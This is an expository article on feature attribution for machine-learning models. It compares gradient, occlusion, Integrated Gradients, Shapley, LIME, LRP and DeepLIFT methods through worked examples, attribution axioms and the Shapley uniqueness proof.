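# Feature attribution from basic principles: axioms, atomic attributions and how the known methods relate

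## What a feature attribution is, and why methods disagree

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input, or feature, a number meant to express how much it mattered to that output. For example, a bank's model might estimate an applicant's probability of default from their income, age and debts, and an attribution would give each of the three a number. Researchers have proposed dozens of rules for computing these numbers, and the rules often give different numbers for the same model and applicant. We can rarely check which rule is right, because a complex model comes with no independent record of how much each input mattered. Some researchers therefore start from basic principles. They first decide what the numbers should mean, then work out which rule produces numbers with that meaning.

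### The definition

A model is a function f that takes an input x with d features and returns one number. For a classifier with many classes, f returns the score of one chosen class. A feature attribution is a rule that takes f and x and returns d numbers, φ₁ to φ_d, one per feature. A positive number usually means that the feature raised the output, and a negative number usually means that it lowered the output.

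Most rules need a third ingredient, a baseline x′, which is the reference input that x is compared with. For example, the claim that an income of 40,000 raised the predicted risk only makes sense relative to some other income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), lists the usual choices of baseline: a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a draw from the training set, or something suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. The natural quantity to divide among the features is then the difference f(x) − f(x′).

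People easily confuse an attribution with two other things. One is global importance, which describes a model's behaviour over a whole population. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, measure it either by how much of the variance in the model's output a feature accounts for or by how much the model's accuracy depends on that feature. A rare medical condition can decide one patient's prediction and still have almost no global importance. (The vocabulary is treacherous here. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use "global" for scores relative to a baseline, even though those scores still concern a single prediction.)

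The other is causal effect. A large score for income means that the model's output depends on the income entry, not that a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay. A pay rise might not even change the model's output by the amount of the score, since it may change the applicant's debts as well. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions can be read causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that people rarely state those assumptions.

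### Five basic rules

The simplest score is the gradient, the partial derivative of the model at the input:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ (x)

It gives the rate at which the output changes when feature i moves a little and everything else stays put. Gradient×Input multiplies that slope by the value of the feature:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ (x)

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between the gradient and Gradient×Input with a model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10). If the investor puts 1,000 into the first investment and 10 into the second, Gradient×Input gives (1,050, 100). The gradient shows where the next dollar would add the most, while Gradient×Input shows how much of the forecast capital comes from each investment.

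Occlusion replaces one feature by its baseline value and records the drop in output:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies by the change in the feature:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In practice software replaces the integral with a sum; *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a recent comparison of methods on tabular data, uses 50 steps.

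Baseline Shapley comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Start at the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in some order. Note how much the output changes at the moment feature i switches. Then average that change over all possible orders. To write this down, let v(S) be the output of the model when the features in the set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. A function v of this kind is a value function: it says what the model outputs when only some features count as present. Then

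φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

On the investment model with a zero baseline, Gradient×Input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley all give (1,050, 100). These methods give the same attributions for any model that simply adds up its features.

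### One model, four different answers

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²·x₂ equals 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so there is one unit of output to account for.

The partial derivatives are 2x₁x₂ and x₁², which equal 2 and 1 at the input. Gradient×Input multiplies each by 1, so its scores are also 2 and 1. For occlusion, setting either feature to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1. Integrated Gradients integrates the derivatives along the line from baseline to input. Both features equal t on this line, so the derivatives are 2t² and t², and integrating them from 0 to 1 gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3. Baseline Shapley averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched from baseline to input. If x₁ switches first, the output stays at f(1, 0) = 0 until x₂ brings it to 1, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. The opposite order reverses these scores,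 so each feature averages 1/2.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient×Input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

None of these is a miscalculation. They answer different questions:

- Gradient: how fast does the output change if I nudge this feature? Near (1, 1), a nudge to x₁ has twice the effect of the same nudge to x₂.
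- Gradient×Input: how fast does the output change if I scale this feature by some percentage? Raising x₁ by 1% adds about 0.02 to the output.
- Occlusion: how much output disappears if this feature alone goes back to baseline? Both features are indispensable, so occlusion counts the same unit twice.
- Integrated Gradients: how much of the output comes from this feature's movement if all features grow from baseline to input in step?
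- Baseline Shapley: how much does switching this feature on add, on average, if the features arrive in random order?

The gradient and Gradient×Input agree here only because both features equal 1. At (2, 1) the gradient is (4, 4), while Gradient×Input gives (8, 4). The gradient also depends on units. Recording x₁ in centimetres instead of metres divides its gradient by 100 but doesn't change the other four scores.

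The methods disagree because f multiplies the two features. Neither feature does anything alone, since f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are both 0. The whole output is an interaction, the part of a model's output that depends on several features jointly, and each method divides it differently. Herbinger and colleagues classify scores by how much of an interaction they include. A "pure" effect counts only what a feature does when it is the only one present, which is 0 for both features here. A "full" effect counts what a feature does when all the others are present. Occlusion measures this and gives each feature 1. The Shapley value is a "partial" effect and gives each feature 1/2. Integrated Gradients also splits the interaction, but gives x₁ twice as much as x₂ because x₁ is squared.

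A single score therefore doesn't show whether a feature's effect depends on the other features. The model (x₁ + x₂)/2 also gets Baseline Shapley scores of (1/2, 1/2) at the same input, and in that model each feature works without the other. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compared each feature's effect alone with its effect alongside the others, and labelled the feature by whether the others amplified it, made it redundant, switched it off, reversed it or left it unchanged. On eight real tabular datasets, 45 to 57% of the feature pairs with nearly identical Shapley-based scores received different labels.

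### SHAP, LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT

SHAP applies the Shapley value to models, usually filling in absent features from a sample of background data instead of a single baseline. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that estimates the result for any model by sampling. LIME approximates the model near the input being explained. As *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes it, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, weights them by their closeness to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for those copies. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

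Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a neural network's output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it in proportion to their weighted activations. DeepLIFT also works backwards through the network, but it passes back the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

### How much the methods disagree on real models

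The polynomial was chosen to make the methods disagree, so it proves little about practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which gave the "disagreement problem" its name, began with interviews of 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They judged conflicts by which features came out on top, in what order, and with what sign. Almost none of them compared the raw numbers, since 24 of the 25 thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable.

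Raw scores from different methods can't always be compared directly. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), for instance, SHAP scores are in units of probability and LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of the feature, so their magnitudes can be compared only after normalization.

Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' criteria into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used tabular, text and image data. One tabular dataset, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite order (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants.

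Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with each other, as did the gradient and SmoothGrad, but agreement between the two pairs was consistently weak. The first pair multiplies the slope by the feature's value or its change from baseline, while the second uses the slope alone. So at least some of the measured disagreement arises because the first pair estimates how much the feature's current value contributes to the output, and the second estimates how much the output would respond to a small change in the feature.

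For a text classifier trained on news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. This measure can exaggerate disagreement, because adding one word to the top of one of two identical lists shifts every other word down a place and reduces the agreement to zero. Less strict measures in the same study showed somewhat less disagreement. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

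In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that included it, and Gradient×Input in 7.0% of those that included it. Their reasons included the method's theory or publication date, a match with their own intuition, and a habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and 36% had no explicit way of resolving them.

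*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports similar disagreement between SHAP and LIME when they rank a credit-risk model's features over the whole dataset. The two top-ten lists share eight features, but their orderings of those eight correlate only weakly (a Kendall coefficient of 0.43, which could be chance with so few features). LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranks eleventh under SHAP.

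Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show how a conclusion about models can depend on the choice of method. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much each network's heatmaps overlapped before and after the last stage of training, on 2,430 images that all three classified correctly throughout. With LayerCAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, InceptionV3 was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With the closely related Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was the most stable, with 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. The top two networks swapped places, but the third, ResNet50V2, came last with both methods, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the result when they call it a complete reversal.

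### Where the disagreement comes from

Some of the disagreement comes from random sampling rather than from definitions. KernelSHAP works by sampling, so its scores can change when it is rerun on an unchanged model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that the top feature stayed the same in 96 to 97% of runs on two datasets, but in only 70% on a third, with randomly drawn background data. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the results of Krishna and colleagues, however, because they ran the sampling methods until the scores settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

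A single method can also give conflicting attributions when its settings change. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) applied occlusion to a network that detects floods in radar images. They varied the size and shape of the hidden patch and replaced it with the minimum value, the average of the background class, a patch from elsewhere, or shuffled pixels. The resulting maps sometimes contradicted each other. Each replacement is a different baseline, and each patch size is a different choice of what counts as one feature, so we should expect the scores to change.

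The remaining causes are structural. Herbinger and colleagues name interactions, as in x₁²·x₂, and dependence between features. Their example of dependence is a model containing the terms x₃ + 2x₄, where x₄ tends to be high when x₃ is high. To find the effect of x₄ with x₃ absent, we can defensibly fill in x₃ in two ways. If we use values from its overall distribution, x₄ contributes 2x₄. If we use values that are typical given x₄, then x₄ also gets credit for the information it carries about x₃.

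To test the diagnosis, they split a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals into regions with weak interactions. After three levels of splitting, the gap between pure and full effects had shrunk to 3 or 4% of its original size for three kinds of model. When they instead split the data to weaken dependence between features, the gap between the two ways of filling in absent features shrank to 11–16% of its original size for individual feature effects. This is good evidence that the two causes are real, but weaker evidence that there are no others, because they define disagreement as a difference in how methods treat interactions or absent features, and a plain gradient treats neither. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) prove a related result for methods that score groups of features, including occlusion, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients.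 They show that interactions between the groups cause the disagreement, and that without these interactions the methods all give the same explanation.

### Features and outputs in text generators

So far we have assumed that we know what the features and the output are. For a language model, we have to choose them. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the same token is first an output and then a feature.

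*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". "Le chien est" deserves much of the credit for helping the model predict "noir" at that step, but "black" is the part of the request that accounts for "noir". Nguyen measured the difference with Integrated Gradients on answers to 120 short factual questions. When every earlier token could receive a score, the model's own words received 29% of the total and the user's question 25%, with the rest going to the system prompt and formatting tokens. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to conclude from this that the question hardly mattered. When the model's own words were held fixed and only the prompt was scored, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed.

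The attribution also depends on which output number we explain, which can be a token's raw score, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. Probability and log-probability always rise and fall together, yet the rankings of prompt tokens they produced had a correlation of only 0.47. These figures come from one method and mainly one model, so the exact sizes may not carry over. The need to choose does carry over, because the function f is undefined until we specify which number it returns and which tokens count as its features.

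### Two ways to choose a rule

Once f, the features and the baseline are fixed, we still have to choose a rule, and there are two main strategies for doing so. One is to lay down axioms, properties that any reasonable score should have, and find which rules satisfy them. Completeness, for example, requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). For x₁²·x₂, this rules out the gradient, Gradient×Input and occlusion, whose scores add up to 3, 3 and 2 instead of 1. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both satisfy completeness but give different scores, so choosing between them requires further axioms.

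The other strategy starts from models so simple that one can decide their scores directly. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that includes handcrafted models, offers some empirical support for this approach. All the methods did well on plain weighted sums, and problems began with models whose gradients jump. An even simpler model outputs 1 inside a box of inputs and 0 everywhere else. A weighted sum of many such boxes can closely approximate a far more complicated model. If the scores add up in the same way, the scores chosen for the boxes determine the scores of every model built from them.

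## The axioms one by one

Axioms appeal to researchers partly because experiments on attributions are hard to interpret. A common test hides the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output falls. But the output may fall only because the model wasn't trained on images with holes in them. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) could not think of an experiment that separated three possible faults: unnatural test data, a flawed model and a flawed attribution method. They instead used axioms to design Integrated Gradients. Several of their axioms come from an older economic literature on how to divide the cost of a shared project.

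### Sensitivity to a difference

If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero score, since no other feature changed.

Sundararajan and colleagues test this axiom on a network with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore rises in step with x until x = 1 and stays at 1 from then on. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so Gradient×Input gives 2 × 0 = 0. Occlusion gives f(2) − f(0) = 1. Integrated Gradients also gives 1, because the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change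 of 2 in x gives 1.

This problem is called saturation. SmoothGrad often avoids it because some of its noisy copies land on the slope, but at the top of a symmetric peak the upward and downward slopes cancel, so it also gives 0. LIME can also fail, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, because all its altered copies may land on the flat stretch.

Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, two variants of the gradient for ReLU networks, fail for a different reason. They pass a signal back through the network and discard it at any ReLU where it is negative. In the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), raising x₂ can only lower the output, so the signal never reaches x₂. Moving from (3, 0) to (3, 1) cuts the output from 2 to 1, yet both methods give x₂ a score of 0.

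A score of 0 is right for some purposes, such as finding which small changes would alter the output at x = 2, since none would. The axiom matters only to someone who wants to account for the difference from the baseline. Even then, it doesn't apply to most inputs, because they differ from the baseline in many features. For example, max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two features, rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). Occlusion gives both features 0, since either one alone keeps the output at 1, but it still satisfies the axiom because two features changed.

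### Completeness

Completeness covers such cases. It requires

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Occlusion fails completeness for max(x₁, x₂) because its scores add up to 0 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness is clearly desirable when the output's numeric value matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. Completeness is also useful for checking software. They find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate Integrated Gradients within 5%, and advise users to add steps if the scores don't add up.

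They say, as do Sarpong and Commey, that completeness implies sensitivity to a difference. This is true only if unchanged features score zero. A rule that always gives the whole difference in output to x₁ is complete, but it credits x₁ even when only x₂ has changed. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley meet this condition, but as a result, a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, even if the model relies on its being black.

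A more basic complaint is that completeness is too easy to satisfy. Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) note in *Soft Local Completeness* that we can give any map of scores the right total by multiplying every score by the same number. Even a flat map, which gives every pixel the same score and explains nothing, can be made to pass this way. They add that several methods that fail completeness do well in evaluations, and conclude that the axiom is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation.

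They propose applying completeness to parts of the image instead. When some patches are blacked out, the scores of the pixels still visible should add up to the output for the masked image minus the output for an all-black one. In their example, a classifier outputs 0.8 for a picture of an owl, and still outputs 0.8 under each of three masks that leave the owl visible. If no score is negative, every pixel that any of the masks hides must score 0. The whole 0.8 then goes to the central stripe, which no mask hides.

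Real models rarely allow an exact solution. Consider x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1) again, with a zero baseline. Either feature alone gives an output of 0, so each should score 0, but their scores should also add up to 1. Weiss Haddad and colleagues therefore minimize the mismatch, called the completeness gap, over many random masks. They square each gap, divide it by the number of visible pixels and average the results, with extra terms that favour smooth maps. Without those terms, the best scores over the example's three possible masks are (1/4, 1/4). These add up to only 1/2, so the soft local version can violate ordinary completeness when features interact. KernelSHAP also fits its scores to masked outputs by weighted least squares, but it holds the total fixed and gives (1/2, 1/2).

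Completeness is more useful for finding faults in an attribution method than for showing that the method is correct. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats Gradient×Input as a rule that passes scores back, one component at a time, through a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It checks whether each component preserves the total score, finds two that change it significantly, and proposes better rules for them.

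### The dummy axiom

The dummy axiom requires a feature to score 0 if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. If a credit model ignores age, for example, age must score 0 for every applicant.

The flat map fails the dummy axiom. A rule that divides f(x) − f(x′) equally among all d features satisfies the other six axioms but fails this one, because it gives credit to features the model never uses. So Weiss Haddad and colleagues are right that completeness alone proves little, but it proves more when combined with dummy. If a model uses only one feature, the two axioms fix every score, giving f(x) − f(x′) to that feature and 0 to the others.

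Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that this combination is too rigid, partly because some natural changes to the axioms lead to contradictions.

Dropping the baseline from completeness, so that the scores must add up to f(x) itself, conflicts with dummy. If a model outputs 5 for every input, it uses no feature, so every score is 0 and the scores add up to 0 instead of 5. The baseline is needed to subtract the part of the output that no feature is responsible for. FullGrad adds a network's constant terms to Gradient×Input so that the scores sum to f(x). Sarpong and Commey's comparison of methods lists FullGrad as satisfying both this form of completeness and dummy, which no method can do.

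Another change is to make dummy local, so that a feature scores 0 at x if it has no effect on the output anywhere within a distance δ of x. This version conflicts with completeness. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and both features are negative at the baseline. At any input where x₁ is greater than δ, the output is 1 everywhere within δ of that input. Local dummy therefore gives both features 0, but completeness requires the scores to add up to 1 − 0 = 1.

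The same conflict occurs in the saturating model, whose output has no jump. The model is flat near x = 2, so for any δ below 1, local dummy requires a score of 0, which the gradient gives, while completeness requires 1. One number can't always both describe the model near x and account for the change in output from the baseline.

Even the ordinary dummy axiom makes sense only for questions about what the model computes, not about what can be inferred from the data. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, but in the lender's data an applicant's income can be inferred exactly from their postcode. If SHAP fills in absent features with values that are typical given the present ones, the postcode gets half the credit, which the axiom forbids. An auditor looking for discrimination by proxy may find that score useful, but it would mislead an engineer debugging the model.

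### Linearity

Linearity requires the scores of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their scores:

φ(a·f + b·g) = a·φ(f) + b·φ(g)

If a bank averages the outputs of two models, for example, the scores for the average should be the average of the scores.

Rescaling Gradient×Input scores to satisfy completeness shows what can go wrong without linearity. For the model x₁² + x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Gradient×Input gives (2, 1). The scores should add up to 2, so we multiply them by 2/3 and get (4/3, 2/3). The rescaled rule satisfies completeness and dummy, but it gives the two features unequal scores even though they don't interact and each adds 1 to the output. Applied to x₁² and x₂ separately, the rule gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), so linearity would require (1, 1) for their sum.

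Some popular methods break linearity anyway. Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, starts from the maps of activations in a network's last convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets any negative total to 0. Now reverse the sign of the network's output. Linearity requires every score to change sign as well, but a region that scored 0.5 now scores 0 instead of −0.5. (Sarpong and Commey list Grad-CAM as linear, although their own formula for it includes this last step.)

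Grad-CAM violates linearity, but this is weak evidence against requiring explanations to be linear. The violation comes entirely from setting negative totals to 0, which hides evidence against the class. Without that step, changing the sign of the output would change the sign of the map exactly. I find it more worrying that linearity depends on how we measure the output. If a bank averages two models' probabilities, linearity lets it average the scores for those probabilities. It can't do the same with scores for log-probabilities, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.

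Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness and dummy but keep linearity, which they call reasonable for any attribution method. They give little further argument for it, but their method of building scores from simple models depends on linearity.

### Symmetry

Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. The symmetry axiom requires such features to get equal scores whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For example, x₁ and x₂ are symmetric in x₁ + x₂, so if both are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the input, they must get equal scores.

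The condition about equal values matters. Without it, the investments in the model x₁ + x₂ would have to score the same even if one were 1,000 and the other 10. Taimeskhanov and Garreau call the version without the condition strong symmetry, and prove that it contradicts completeness, dummy and linearity together. Their model adds 1 to the output if x₁ ≥ 0 and another 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and both features are negative in the baseline. Consider the input (1, −1):

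1. The first part of the model uses only x₁, and its output has risen by 1, so completeness and dummy give it scores of (1, 0).
2. The second part uses only x₂, and its output hasn't changed, so its scores are (0, 0).
3. By linearity, the whole model's scores are (1, 0).
4. Swapping the features never changes the model, so strong symmetry requires the two scores to be equal, and they are not.

Ordinary symmetry avoids this contradiction because it applies only when the features have equal values, so it leaves most cases open. An example is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two features, at (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), since x₁ is the smaller feature all along the straight line from the baseline. Baseline Shapley gives (1/2, 1/2), since changing either feature alone leaves the output at zero. Both methods satisfy symmetry, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit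 that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. The axiom still has large consequences, because it singles out the straight line among the paths along which one could average the gradient.

When a model f treats two features alike, there is no reason to favour either one without causal knowledge that isn't in f. Such knowledge could justify unequal treatment. For example, if an applicant's income determines how much they can borrow, there is a case for crediting income before debt, even if f treats the two alike.

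### Implementation invariance

Two networks can have different layers and weights and still compute the same function. Implementation invariance requires them to get the same scores. Methods that use only a model's outputs or its gradients satisfy this automatically, as Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, point out. DeepLIFT and LRP also use what happens inside the network, and Sundararajan and colleagues show the consequences with two small networks:

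A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The numbers inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0. So A and B always have the same output. That output is 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

DeepLIFT's standard rule, Rescale, multiplies the contributions to each unit's change in input by the ratio of the unit's change in output to its change in input. In network A, x₁ contributes 3 to the change in the outer ReLU's input and x₂ contributes −1. That input rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the output rises by only 1, from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions and gives (1.5, −0.5).

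Network B subtracts the 1 inside x₁'s branch, which reduces the contribution of x₁ from 3 to 2. The outer ReLU then passes on the whole change, and DeepLIFT gives (2, −1). The subtraction therefore affects only the attribution of x₁, rather than both attributions as in A. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

LRP can also score the two networks differently, which the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) traces to the custom rules such methods use to pass scores back. If the rule gives the constant −1 no share of the credit, LRP gives the same two answers as DeepLIFT. If the rule gives the constant a share in proportion to its size, LRP gives (3, −1) for both networks. It then agrees with Gradient×Input and satisfies invariance in this example, but the scores of the two features no longer add up to 1.

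A method that breaks implementation invariance can break other axioms too. Suppose a larger network runs A and B side by side and subtracts B's output from A's. This network always outputs 0, so it depends on neither feature, but DeepLIFT gives (−0.5, 0.5) and so fails the dummy axiom. If the network also multiplies x₁ by 3 at the start, DeepLIFT gives the same scores for the input (1, 1), so it fails symmetry as well.

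*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that scores from methods that violate this axiom may carry information about the network's architecture, but someone studying how the network reaches its answer might want that information. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can arrive at different weights for the same function by chance, and that scores shouldn't depend on such accidents. The scores are also a poor way to learn about the mechanism, since nobody could tell from (2, −1) that network B subtracts 1 in a different place from network A.

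### Continuity in the input

Nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical scores. Ancona and colleagues state this axiom for models with a continuous output, where a tiny change in the input barely changes the prediction and so should barely change its explanation.

Integrated Gradients can fail this test. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, it gives (1, 0) at the input (1, 1.01) and (0, 1) at (1.01, 1). The output is 1 both times, but all the credit moves from one feature to the other. The plain gradient does the same. This can happen in ordinary networks, because x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes the minimum exactly. DeepLIFT's attributions also jump on that network. Baseline Shapley gives (1/2, 1/2) at both inputs. Sarpong and Commey say that Integrated Gradients is continuous, but that holds only for smooth models, whose gradients don't jump.

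*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a stronger property for SmoothGrad and for a version of LIME designed for continuous data. With enough samples, the scores change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. SmoothGrad gains this stability by blurring f, but its scores are then the exact gradient of the blurred version, so they explain a slightly different model.

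A sudden change in the scores may also be accurate. If a factory can build min(x₁, x₂) cars from x₁ bodies and x₂ engines, the bottleneck switches when one number overtakes the other. But someone who sees the scores for a single input cannot tell that a tiny change would reverse them. Two almost identical loan applicants who got opposite explanations would have good reason to distrust both.

### Which methods satisfy which axioms

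"Smooth only" means a method is continuous for smooth models but can jump on ReLU networks. "Difference" is short for sensitivity to a difference, and "invariance" for implementation invariance.

| Method | Difference | Completeness | Dummy | Linearity | Symmetry | Invariance | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | smooth only |
| Gradient×Input | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | smooth only |
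| SmoothGrad | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Occlusion | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | smooth only |
| Baseline Shapley | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | smooth only |
| Equal split | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

LRP is missing because its entries depend on the propagation rule, and Grad-CAM because it scores regions of an image instead of input features.

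Baseline Shapley satisfies all seven axioms, so they don't contradict each other. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that three particular changes to the basic axioms fail. They also suggest that adding to, strengthening or weakening these axioms seems inevitably to make them incoherent, but their proofs don't establish this broader claim.

We also shouldn't choose a method by counting the axioms it satisfies. Equal split satisfies six of the seven, more than the gradient or DeepLIFT, even though it uses only the model's outputs at the input and the baseline.

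## When axioms single out one method: Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry, but they give x₁²·x₂ different scores, so those four axioms can't single out one method for models with continuous features. Supporters of each method still cite a uniqueness theorem, a proof that only one rule satisfies a given list of axioms. The theorem behind Shapley values is correct, but it concerns games rather than models. The original theorem for Integrated Gradients was false, and later authors repaired it by adding axioms.

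### Shapley's theorem and its proof

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide what they earn together. A game assigns to each group S of players the amount v(S) it could earn on its own, with v = 0 for the empty group. Shapley proved that exactly one rule for dividing the earnings satisfies the game versions of completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to what all the players earn together. A dummy is a player who never changes what a group earns, and two players are symmetric if they add the same amount to every group containing neither. To apply this rule to a model, we treat the features as players and use the value function as v, shifted so that it is 0 for the empty group.

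The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists only three axioms, because Shapley combined completeness and dummy into one. Under this combined axiom, if the players outside a group T never make a difference, the members of T must share exactly v(T).

The proof begins with simple games called unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a group T, any group that contains all of T earns 1 and every other group earns 0. Players outside T never make a difference, so they score 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they score the same, and by completeness each scores 1/|T|, where |T| is the number of members. If groups containing T earn w instead of 1, each member scores w/|T|.

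Every other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. To find the weights, start with single players and work up to larger groups. The weight of T is v(T) minus the weights of all the smaller groups inside T, which makes the sum correct for every group in turn. Airiau, in *The Shapley Value*, reaches the same result by counting: there are 2ᵈ − 1 non-empty groups and equally many unanimity games, so the games form a basis. Linearity then fixes every score:

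φᵢ = Σ w(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over all groups T that contain i.

Suppose an applicant's income alone raises a credit score by 4 points, low debts alone raise it by 2, and the two together raise it by 10. The weights are 4 for income, 2 for debts and 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 for the pair. Income gets 4 + 4/2 = 6 and debts get 2 + 4/2 = 4. Averaging over orders gives the same result. For instance, income adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, which averages to 6.

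Weights can also be negative. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, each feature alone has weight 1 and the pair has weight −1, so each feature scores 1/2. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* recounts that Shapley stated his theorem only for superadditive games, where merging two separate groups never lowers their total value. The maximum isn't superadditive, and neither are many models, but the proof above doesn't use superadditivity, so the result holds for all games.

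Dropping any one of the four axioms allows other rules. Without completeness we could use occlusion, and without the dummy axiom we could split the total equally among all players. Without linearity we could split it equally among the players who aren't dummies, which gives (5, 5) in the credit example. Without symmetry we could add the players in one fixed order.

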